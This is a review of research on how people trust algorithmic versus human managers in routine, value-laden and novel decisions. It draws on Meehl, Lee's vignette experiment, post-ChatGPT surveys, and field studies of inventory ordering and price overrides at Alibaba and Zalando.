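# Trust in AI and human managers: how it differs between routine, value-laden and novel decisions

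## Decision quality, trust and types of task

Organisations use software to make or recommend decisions that a manager would otherwise make, such as how much stock to order, who works which shift and which applicants to interview. Some of these systems are statistical formulas with two or three inputs. Others are agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can read a file, compare the options and carry out the choice. Research on how far people trust such systems grew out of a dispute among psychologists in the 1940s and 1950s over whether a formula could predict the behaviour of patients and students better than a clinician. Economists, management researchers and computer scientists have since joined in. They have found that some people follow software too readily, while others reject it when it would have served them better. The kind of decision may explain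 part of the difference.

### Measured and perceived quality

Measured decision quality is how good a decision proved to be, judged by an outcome such as profit, empty shelves or how long a new employee stayed. Perceived decision quality is how good people believe a decision is, or expect it to be, whatever the outcome. Perceived quality can change while measured quality stays the same. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph of a stranger and asked them to guess the stranger's weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth, so its measured quality was the same for all participants. Some read that an algorithm had produced the figure, and the rest read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. (Both descriptions were honest, since averaging is a simple algorithm.) On average,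 participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Their confidence in their own answers also rose more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

That result is an example of algorithm appreciation, which means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's decision or advice to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. Other experiments have found aversion, so neither reaction is universal.

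### What makes a decision routine, value-laden or novel

Four properties of a decision affect both its measured and its perceived quality. The first is whether the people concerned agree on the goal, because data cannot settle which choice was best if they disagree. The second is how many comparable cases the decision-maker can learn from. The third is how soon feedback arrives. A shop learns within days that it ordered too much milk, while a company may wait years to learn that it promoted the wrong person. The fourth is whether the data include the relevant facts. Facts that a manager knows but nobody has entered into the system, such as a road closure next week or an employee's sick parent, are private information.

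A routine, data-intensive decision is one that an organisation makes often, with a clear goal, many past examples and quick feedback. A value-laden decision weighs interests, fairness or dignity, so reasonable people disagree about it and no single measure can be used to determine which choice was best. A novel decision arises in circumstances unlike those in the records the decision-maker learned from.

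These labels describe properties of a decision, and a decision can have one property without the others. The examples below are rough, and a particular firm might fill in some cells differently.

| Decision | Is the goal agreed? | Comparable past cases | Feedback | Are the relevant facts in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering milk for a supermarket | Yes | Thousands | Days | Mostly |
| Sharing out weekend shifts | On filling the shifts, yes; on fairness, no | Thousands | Days | Partly |
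| Releasing a prisoner on parole | No | Thousands | Months or years | Partly |
| Entering a foreign market for the first time | Usually | Few | Years | Few of them |
| Choosing whom to lay off in an unprecedented crisis | No | Almost none | Months or years | Few of them |

Assigning weekend shifts is both routine and value-laden. The employer has a clear goal, to staff every hour at a tolerable cost, and quickly learns whether the rota worked. But staff may disagree about whether seniority, childcare or strict rotation should decide who gets Saturday off.

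Parole decisions involve the same mixture, though feedback is slower. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess built a parole score for Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess hoped that a score would make parole fairer and less political. Critics of today's versions object that an opaque system should not affect anyone's basic rights, and making the score more accurate would not address that objection.

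A decision can also change type over time. Anyone who uses a formula fitted to last year's customers or applicants assumes that next year's will resemble them, and Recht notes that populations often change faster than anyone updates the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay fixed for decades even though they lose their value within years. A decision that looks routine may by then be partly novel without anyone having noticed.

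### Prediction and judgment

Economists divide decision-making into prediction and judgment, which helps clarify what a decision system does. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) defines prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgment as assigning values to their consequences. This meaning of "judgment" is narrower than the everyday one, which can include any wise choice.

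The same economists set out the theory in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018). A decision-maker chooses an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. Given some evidence s, the best action is the one that maximises the expected payoff:

Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ), summed over the possible states θ.

Prediction gives P(θ | s), the probability of each state θ given the evidence s, and judgment gives u(x, θ), the payoff from taking action x in state θ. In this model, someone has to spend time and effort working out the payoffs, whereas textbook decision theory assumes they are known.

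One of their examples is credit-card fraud. A bank that knew whether each transaction was fraudulent would need very little judgment. It would approve the honest ones and refuse the rest. If it is unsure, it has to know how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank $100 and refusing an honest customer costs it $5 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5%, since 0.05 × $100 roughly equals 0.95 × $5. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 instead, the threshold rises to about 17%. Given the same predicted chance of fraud, anywhere between these two thresholds, the bank should refuse the transaction in the first case and approve it in the second.

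Even highly routine decisions, such as those about card fraud, involve judgment. A bank can automate them because someone can set the costs once, in advance, and few people will dispute the figures. With weekend shifts, people disagree about the payoff function u(x, θ) itself. An excellent forecast of who will turn up on Saturday does not show how much a parent's Saturday is worth compared with a student's. In novel decisions, the probabilities are hard to estimate because there are few past cases, and the payoffs may be hard to set too if no one has had to think about them before.

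In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb further divide judgment into payoff judgment and opportunity judgment. Payoff judgment is knowing which action suits a given situation, as when a physician with a diagnosis knows which treatment to give. Their model multiplies the value of the diagnosis by α, the probability that the physician can identify a treatment, so even a perfect diagnosis has no value if α is zero. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see that something could be improved. For example, a system that ranks applicants perfectly may still fail to detect that the firm is advertising the wrong job.

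It is now less clear how much judgment only people can exercise. The 2018 model was built on the assumption that only people could do it, and AI at the time was described as a technology of prediction. By 2025, Agrawal and colleagues accepted that generative AI, which includes language models, provides aspects of both kinds of judgment. They still hold that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment beforehand, and they regard fully automated systems as brittle when the stakes are high.

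### Formulas against experts

The evidence on prediction is old and unusually one-sided. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl collected existing studies that compared experts' judgments with predictions made mechanically from a formula or table, using the same kind of information. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly relevance is defined, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl was cautious about generalizing this result, as nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from serious mental illness.

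One study bears closely on managers who overrule software. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students, each time straight after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour and with access to several test results and a personal inventory. A formula that used only one test score and the student's rank in high school had a significantly smaller average error. Eleven of the counsellors did worse than the formula, and the three who did better did so by margins that chance could explain. Counsellors who saw the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than that forecast, although this result was only borderline statistically significant. But the weaker counsellors caught up with the better ones once they could use the formula's forecasts.

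Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared mechanical prediction with expert judgement. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. The advantage held across types of judge, levels of experience and kinds of data, and it was larger when the experts had interview material. The studies mostly did not involve business decisions, but they still support a strong starting presumption in favour of mechanical prediction for, say, hiring, and a weaker one for strategy.

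Experts seem to make mistakes mainly when they combine facts. In another study from Meehl's book, skilled readers of interview records rated specific factors in each case. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with clients' progress in a new sample of 47 clients. When the same readers forecast progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another.

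Recht gives a mathematical reason why the formula is so hard to beat. Take all the cases that look identical in the data, and let q be the share of them in which the event happened. If p is the forecast for each of these cases and S is the scoring rule, the average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The expression contains nothing about any individual, so the best forecast p depends only on q and the scoring rule. A common rule is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Under this rule, the best forecast is exactly q. If 70 of 100 past recruits with the same record stayed for a year, forecasting 0.7 for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 0.9 gives 0.25. An expert with the same data can at best match the 0.21. Recht concludes that the rules of the contest nearly decide the winner. These rules are a short list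 of possible outcomes, machine-readable data and scoring by averages, and without them the result no longer follows. Recht adds that the person affected by a decision cares more about the individual case than about the average, which is one reason why a decision can score well and still seem poor to that person.

Meehl recognised that the most obvious way for an expert to beat a formula is to know a decisive fact that the formula lacks. In his example, a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table, which has no entry for broken legs, will still give 90%. Such rare, decisive facts are now known as "broken legs", and managers find them in private information. But Meehl treated an expert's claim to have spotted an exception as a prediction like any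 other, so one can count how often such claims are right. If the expert's record is still worse than the table's, it is sensible to ignore the claim. A manager with real private information should override the system sometimes. How often that happens, and how often the supposed broken leg is only a hunch, needs to be measured separately for each kind of decision. The answer may also change as language models turn more letters, notes and conversations into data that a system can use.

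### How researchers study trust

Much of the evidence on perceived quality comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge a short written scenario. Researchers randomly vary one detail, here usually whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, which lets them attribute differences in ratings to that detail. The method is inexpensive and suits value-laden decisions, which would often be wrong to stage for real. But no one is actually hired or fired, so there are no outcomes to measure, and people's reactions to an imaginary algorithm may change after six months of working under a real one.

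Advice-taking tasks, like the one with the photograph, record what people do with advice. The usual measure is weight on advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, giving the advice a weight of 45%. This weight needs to be compared with the weight given to human advice, because people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, even though splitting the difference would usually make them more accurate. A participant who discounts an algorithm's advice may therefore just prefer their own opinion. Logg and colleagues designed their experiments around this problem. However, the method requires a numerical answer, which a question such as whether a dismissal is fair does not have.

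Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. They also distinguished appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A worker who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without showing any ability to tell right advice from wrong. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so much remains unknown about experienced managers.

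Some companies log overrides, the cases where a human replaces a system's recommendation with a different decision. These logs record what managers did at work over thousands of decisions, with their own results at stake, but rarely why they did it. Managers also choose which recommendations to override, so the overridden cases may have been harder from the start, and a simple comparison of results can make managers' judgment look better or worse than it was. Often no one can observe what would have happened if the manager had followed the recommendation.

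Field experiments address the problem of selection by randomizing within a working organisation. Researchers might, for example, randomly assign some managers to a group that can override a system and others to a group that must follow its recommendations, then compare the results. This provides the best available evidence on measured decision quality, but only for that firm and that system. It doesn't show what employees thought unless researchers also asked them. For value-laden decisions, people may also disagree about which outcomes to measure. A scheduling trial that measures only labour costs, for example, gives no weight to employees' weekends. The method rarely suits novel decisions because a randomized trial needs many similar cases.

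## Four management decisions judged in one experiment

In September 2016 Min Kyung Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a vignette experiment on four decisions that companies had begun to hand over to software. Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) reported that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager, but trusted it far less than a manager to choose applicants or rate employees. Later researchers have reused the scenarios and disagreed about how to explain the results.

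### The scenarios and the questions

Each participant read a short account of one workplace in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision. The wording was otherwise the same. In a factory, the decision-maker used records of past breakdowns to choose which machine part a worker called Chris should check. In a coffee shop, it called Riley in for the afternoon with a few hours' notice because customer numbers were rising. In a technology company, it reviewed thousands of applications for engineering jobs, including Alex's, and picked the top candidates for interview. In a call centre, it rated Jayln on the content and tone of past calls. Participants in the algorithm groups also read a definition explaining that a computer made the decision without human intervention.

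Lee thought that assigning and scheduling work required "mechanical" skills, such as processing numbers, and that hiring and evaluation required "human" skills, such as subjective judgment and sensitivity to emotion. None of the four decisions was novel. The mechanical ones were roughly routine and data-intensive, and the human ones were roughly value-laden, although scheduling had features of both.

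Lee recruited 321 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and paid each a dollar. After removing those who failed attention checks, rushed, lived outside the United States or were otherwise unsuitable, Lee had 228 left. Each participant saw only one scenario with one decision-maker, so nobody compared a manager with an algorithm directly.

Participants rated how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to make a "good-quality" decision of the kind described, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (extreme trust). The trust rating therefore measures perceived decision quality. They also rated how fair the decision was to the worker, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

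| Decision | Trust in manager | Trust in algorithm | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 5.33 | 5.52 | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Work scheduling | 3.66 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Hiring | 5.37 | 3.55 | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Work evaluation | 5.00 | 2.48 | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences in hiring and evaluation are large, and chance alone would produce gaps of that size less than once in 10,000 experiments. None of the differences in assignment and scheduling is statistically significant, but real differences may still exist. Going by Lee's standard errors, the true difference in trust for work assignment could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 points in the manager's favour to 0.7 in the algorithm's. For scheduling, it could lie anywhere from 1.2 points in the manager's favour to 0.5 in the algorithm's, so a fairly large preference for human schedulers could have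 gone undetected.

Participants also estimated how happy, proud, angry or frustrated the worker would feel. They expected Alex and Jayln to feel worse about an algorithm's decision than about a manager's. For Chris and Riley, the estimates did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the manager. Lee had instead expected weaker emotions towards algorithms, because people don't credit them with intentions.

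### Why algorithms seemed less fair

Lee had also predicted that people would find algorithms fairer than managers in hiring and evaluation, because an algorithm applies the same procedure to everyone and has no moods or favourites, while a manager has a lot of room for favouritism in these decisions. Instead, participants rated managers as fairer, by 1.6 points for hiring and 2.7 for evaluation.

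Participants' written explanations help show why. A minority reasoned as Lee had expected, writing that an algorithm could keep prejudice or favouritism out of hiring. Most of those who read about the hiring algorithm doubted that it could recognise a good candidate. They thought it would search for key phrases and miss qualities that are hard to quantify, such as personality. One participant worried that it would discriminate, since a name can hint at ethnicity and a graduation date at age. In the call-centre scenario, most participants thought that software couldn't judge tone of voice or human interaction, and some feared that a few bad days would unfairly lower a good employee's rating.

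These people thought an algorithm would leave the same relevant facts out of everyone's case, even if it treated everyone alike. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* develops this explanation, called reductionism, in which people being evaluated assume that an algorithm ignores qualitative information and context, and so believe it uses less accurate information than a person who reaches the identical decision. The belief resembles Meehl's point about broken legs, except that participants in Lee's experiment had no evidence that the manager knew anything extra and simply assumed it. They usually explained their trust by saying that someone in the manager's job must be qualified to do it. In the factory scenario, several people did not fully trust the algorithm because it might have glitches, but nobody mentioned that a manager might make a mistake.

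Some participants objected for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine", and others called it disrespectful for software to evaluate a person. Lee acknowledged that this feeling might persist however much the software improved.

### What the four scenarios leave open

Lee divided the tasks into mechanical and human ones based on a pilot survey of 21 people. They rated each task from 1 (algorithms would do it better) to 3 (managers would do it better), and the averages were 1.4 for work assignment, 1.65 for scheduling, 2.5 for hiring and 2.9 for evaluation. The sample was small, but a larger survey gave similar results. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), 397 people, mostly in Britain, rated software at 13 tasks from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). Making work schedules scored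 about 3.7, evaluating application documents 2.7 and evaluating job interviews 2.1.

The pilot makes the main result on trust less surprising. Asking whether an algorithm would evaluate staff better than a manager is nearly the same as asking whether it would evaluate them well, so people should answer both questions similarly. The fairness ratings are more informative, because a person can think a system is accurate and still find it unfair.

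A bigger problem is that the two pairs of tasks differ in several ways. Both human tasks involve judging a person, while both mechanical tasks involve allocating work. A bad evaluation can also lead to someone losing their job, whereas an order to check a machine part will not. The software used numbers in the factory and the coffee shop, but had to interpret written or spoken language in the other two workplaces. People may therefore have objected to being judged, to the stakes or to the kind of data, and four scenarios are too few to separate these explanations from the need for human skills. A better test would include a judgment of a person based on simple counts, such as rating warehouse staff by parcels packed, and an allocation that needs social insight, such as deciding which colleagues should share an office.

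Scheduling fits the pattern poorly. Participants gave low ratings whether the manager or the algorithm had called Riley in, mainly because of the short notice. Trust in the manager was 1.7 points lower for scheduling than for work assignment. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the manager and the algorithm in hiring, so the decision itself affected trust about as much as who made it. Several participants also objected that the algorithm lacked private information about how far Riley had to travel and what plans Riley had already made, even though Lee had classed scheduling as a mechanical task.

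The samples were small, with an average of 57 people per scenario, or about 28 for each decision-maker. One question measured trust and one measured fairness, so a slight change in wording could have moved the scores. The workplaces were imaginary, as in any vignette experiment. Lee pointed to a laboratory study of a real task in which people found an algorithm's division of the work less fair than one made by people. Experiments on people who actually work under AI managers have given contradictory results, according to *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025).

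### A replication with six names for the software

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* also directly replicates two of Lee's scenarios, the factory and the call centre, with 622 new participants. The wording was almost unchanged, but the software was called by one of six names. Average trust, again on the seven-point scale, was as follows.

| Who decided | Work evaluation | Work assignment |
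|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| A sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| An algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| A robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| An automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| A computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| An artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For evaluation, people trusted the manager significantly more than the software under every name and also found the manager fairer, so Lee's finding on evaluation looks solid. The tie in work assignment held up only in part. Participants thought the software was as fair as the manager under every name, but they trusted it significantly less under four of the six names, including "algorithm", the word Lee had used. The safer conclusion is that people distrust software less in work assignment than in evaluation, not that the distrust disappears.

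The label also changed how much the task mattered. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.1 points less than the manager in evaluation, but only 0.4 points less in assignment. For a "sophisticated statistical model", the gaps were 0.9 and 0.8, nearly the same for both tasks. The pattern that Lee found therefore depends partly on what people imagine the software to be. Perhaps they imagine a statistical model as more careful than an AI when it rates a person, and as needlessly elaborate when it assigns maintenance jobs, though the experiment did not test this.

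### Other comparisons of management tasks

Public employees made a similar distinction in two experiments on simple and complex decisions. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, surveyed 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees about procedural justice, meaning how fair they thought the process was, regardless of the outcome. Université Laval's summary of the research, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, gives setting an employee's daily expense allowance as an example of a simple decision and evaluating an employee's performance as an example of a complex one. Each Dutch participant rated a simple and a complex decision made in the same way, while the British participants rated every combination of manager and algorithm.

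Using an algorithm made simple decisions seem fairer. The employees saw managers as subjective and biased and algorithms as objective, which is how Lee had expected people to think about hiring. People seem to value impartiality most when they believe the rules already cover everything relevant. For complex decisions, the employees preferred a process that involved a manager to one that an algorithm ran alone. But letting the manager consult an algorithm could make the process seem fairer than having the manager decide unaided, so they objected mainly to replacing the manager.

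Nagtegaal's division has a weakness similar to Lee's. These experiments did not distinguish decisions that were complex because they were technically difficult from decisions that were complex because people could disagree about their goals. The participants all did office or customer-service work, so teachers, nurses and police officers might answer differently.

Research on particular kinds of decision is mostly consistent with Lee's findings about judgments of people. In the four studies in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, participants acting as job applicants found recruitment by algorithm less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped them. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, compared six personnel functions and found that people generally felt more respected when a human decided.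 Uber drivers also distinguish between tasks. *Fair dealings with algorithms* surveyed 435 of them and found that some of the signs they used to judge an algorithm's fairness applied only to matching or only to performance evaluation.

A German experiment produced a different ranking. Pomrehn and Wehner (2025), in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management*, showed 354 employees a scenario about allocating work, allocating training or evaluating performance. They adapted the work and evaluation scenarios from Lee and expected the strongest objections to algorithms in training and evaluation. When the scenario gave little detail about how the decision worked, replacing the manager with an algorithm lowered employees' sense of having a fair chance to show their abilities ("opportunity to perform"). On a five-point scale, it fell by about 1.2 points for work allocation, 0.8 for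 evaluation and 0.3 for training. Employees also found algorithms creepier than managers, by about the same amount in all three tasks.

This reversal comes partly from the scores for human managers. Participants felt they had a better chance to show their abilities when a manager allocated work than when a manager evaluated them. Under an algorithm, work allocation and evaluation scored equally low, so the gap between manager and algorithm was larger for work allocation. Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that German employees may see work allocation as part of their relationship with a supervisor, and that online learning has made software more familiar in training, but they tested neither idea. Because they did not measure trust or overall fairness, their experiment does not contradict Lee's trust scores. It is evidence, however, against a general rule that employees mind algorithms least when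 the task is mechanical.

### Since the spread of language models

Lee expected the boundary between human and mechanical tasks to move. Speech recognition had once seemed to need a person, and Lee thought that assessing applications or understanding social interactions might be next. People might then stop caring whether a person or software made such decisions. Language models have since made some of the participants' objections out of date, such as the idea that software can only look for key phrases in a CV, but public opinion about hiring has changed much less.

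Acceptance of AI decisions fell in Switzerland between surveys taken before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners, in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, with about 1,500 people each time. On average, the share of answers rating an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying that only humans should decide rose from 18% to 26%. Choosing whom to interview on the basis of a CV, which is close to Lee's hiring task, was among the least acceptable uses both times. Opposition to more routine uses, such as setting insurance premiums from a customer's claims history, also grew. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the change, and the surveys measured whether people accept AI decisions,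 not whether the AI would decide well.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is closer to Lee's comparison because it asked whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people at these tasks, rather than better. But the share hardly changed for hiring recommendations, so on this evidence the gap in hiring has not narrowed. The survey did not cover work assignment or performance evaluation, so it cannot show whether the difference between Lee's two kinds of task has changed.

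## Ordering stock and setting prices

Ordering stock is closer to a purely routine, data-intensive decision than any of Lee's four scenarios, and discounting unsold clothes is also close to one. Researchers can measure the quality of managers' and the AI's decisions by comparing firms' override logs with what the firms earned. The share of recommendations that managers override also roughly indicates how much they trust the AI.

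### A worked order

Suppose a café buys sandwiches for $4 each, sells them for $10 and throws away any left at closing time. Daily demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so customers want between 80 and 120 sandwiches on about two days in three.

Each sandwich sold earns $6, and each one left over loses $4. The café should keep adding sandwiches to the order until the next one has only a 40% chance of selling, because 0.4 × $6 then equals 0.6 × $4. At that point the order covers the whole day's demand 60% of the time. More generally, the best order covers demand with probability

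profit per unit sold ÷ (profit per unit sold + loss per unit unsold) = 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6.

Operations researchers call this number the critical fractile. On a normal curve, 60% of the area lies below the point 0.253 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.253 × 20, or about 105 sandwiches. Its expected profit is about $523 a day, compared with $520 for an order of 100 and $474 for an order of 130.

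In the economists' terms, the bell curve is the prediction, and the $6 and $4 are the judgment. If the supplier raised its price to $7, the critical fractile would fall to 0.3 and the best order to about 90, even if the forecast stayed the same. As with card fraud, nobody has to debate these amounts, because they can be calculated from the menu price and the supplier's invoice.

The café knows by closing time whether it ran out, but it learns little from a single day. Ordering 105 sandwiches instead of 100 loses $20 on the 50% of days when demand is 100 or less, and gains $30 on the 40% of days when demand is at least 105. The five extra sandwiches earn about $2.50 a day on average, yet a manager would see all five go to waste more often than all five sell. Software can detect such a small gain by pooling results from thousands of days and products, and can then apply the same rule every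 day.

Real orders are more complicated because deliveries take days, leftover stock carries over, and a shop that has run out of a product cannot tell how many more customers would have bought it. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepStock* that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba finds the cost of a missed sale too hard to measure, so it tracks the share of days on which a product sells out and how long goods stay in the warehouse. Someone still has to weigh these two measures against each other. In one test, the company treated a cut of one percentage point in stock-outs as worth about two days less in storage. Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, that managers still decide which objectives matter, check whether a model's assumptions fit the situation and make exceptions when conditions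 change.

### Algorithms against human buyers at Alibaba

Alibaba's human buyers used to receive recommendations from an algorithm, which they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied a newer system whose orders were final. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the trial in *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*. Alibaba began testing the system in April 2020 at a Freshippo supermarket in Shanghai, then ran a competition between algorithmic and human buyers at its online mall, Tmall, from August 2020 to November 2021. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, and the fourth taught at Chicago Booth.

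The algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions produce good results. They drew on data such as page views and social media trends. A later version also learned how suppliers respond to orders. For example, it might estimate that doubling an order would lengthen delivery time by 30% and reduce the share of the order the supplier could fill by 20%.

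The algorithms ran out of stock less often than the human buyers and held less inventory. A buyer can easily prevent shortages by ordering too much, or reduce inventory by ordering too little, so doing better on both is good evidence of better ordering. The researchers estimated that, for goods with daily sales of $10 million, the first version could add $19 million a year to profits and the version that modelled suppliers could add $31 million.

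Chinese cities went in and out of lockdown during the study, and human buyers responded by placing larger orders. Their products still sold out more often than those managed by the algorithms. Linwei Xin, the Chicago researcher, attributes this mainly to slower deliveries, since large orders took longer to arrive when every retailer wanted more stock. Suppose a buyer who normally receives 100 units after ten days doubles the order. Under the estimates above, the supplier would send 160 units on the thirteenth day, and the shelf could be empty for three days. Panic buying of this kind also contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which modest changes in what shoppers buy cause much larger swings in orders further up the supply chain.

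This is evidence that algorithms do not always do worse than people in unusual conditions. The lockdowns were new, but they affected delivery times and quantities, which the algorithm already monitored. It would probably have performed less well in a disruption that did not show up in its data.

However, the algorithms did best with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, while people continued to manage many fast-moving ones, such as toilet paper, and products with frequent promotions. If the human buyers managed more of the goods that shoppers were hoarding, that would explain part of the difference in stock-outs. Xin also pointed out that suppliers sometimes give human buyers inside information that no model captures.

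Alibaba has since automated much more of its ordering. By October 2025, according to Xie and colleagues, a single system was ordering every product that the company itself sells on Tmall, over 100,000 of them, for about 20 warehouses. A neural network chooses a target level of stock for each product, and a classical rule turns the target into an order:

order = target − (stock in the warehouse + stock on its way), or zero if the result is negative.

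The researchers added this rule and another that ties larger orders to higher past and forecast demand, because the learning method did badly without them. On historical data, an unconstrained version left products out of stock on an extra 10% of days and kept goods in the warehouse about six days longer. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, says unconstrained systems sometimes fail to learn even not to place a large order when the warehouse is already full.

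An early pilot reduced storage time by more than nine days, but Alibaba had picked problem products, which had the most room to improve. The main rollout, in April 2025, gives a better idea of the usual gain. Imported goods spent about one day less in storage and domestic goods two days less, with no clear change in stock-outs. These comparisons are with Alibaba's earlier software, so they do not show how far ahead of human buyers the new system is.

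### What overrides do to profit

Most firms let managers make the final decision. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) tested how this affects profit at a retailer of car replacement parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) that the merchants in this experiment rejected 71% of the tool's recommendations.

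Overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants have better information than the tool when it has little sales history to learn from. For instance, a merchant may know how many cars of a recent model are on the road, even if its parts have only recently gone on sale. The merchant can add little to the tool's recommendation for a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years. Ordering a growing product is therefore a less routine decision than ordering a mature one.

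Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, ran two larger experiments on prices. Its algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, then chooses the discount that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can choose a deeper discount instead, and did so for about 7% of daily prices.

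The first experiment in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested only the less promising half of the managers' overrides. The researchers used the company's own forecasts to rank each override by how its expected profit margin compared with that of the algorithm's price. For about 33,000 products in 12 countries, they then blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without telling the category managers. Blocking raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profits rose by 237%. The profit increase is so large in percentage terms partly because these products earned little to begin with, and some groups of them lost money.

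The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Among products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly overall. But blocking the half of the overrides with higher predicted quality reduced profits. Blocking the other half seemed to raise them, as in the first experiment, though this time the effect was not statistically significant. Both experiments lasted only about two weeks, too short to show the eventual cost of clearing unsold clothes.

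Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should screen managers' price overrides instead of accepting or blocking them all. The company's own forecasts could identify the best overrides, partly because Zalando stops its algorithm from making sudden or drastic price changes in case a forecast is wrong. Managers can exceed those limits, and some of the most profitable overrides may have been discounts that the forecasts already supported but the limits ruled out. If so, these managers contributed confidence in a price more than new information about it.

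Prices between businesses seem to leave more room for private information. Salespeople at an American aluminium retailer quote a separate price for each order, often after a phone call in which they may sense how much the client is willing to pay. Karlinsky Shichor built a statistical model of each salesperson from that person's past quotes for *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (2018), a thesis later developed into a paper with Oded Netzer. The model used facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and who the client was, but no information from the phone calls.

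The field experiment covered more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days. Salespeople first entered their own price. For a random selection of quotes, they then saw their model's price and could revise theirs. Seeing the model's price raised profits by up to 10%, or about $9.50 per item quoted, even though salespeople usually kept their original price. The model had learned only from the salespeople, so it could only have helped by applying their usual policy more consistently. This agrees with older evidence that experts make mistakes mainly when they combine facts.

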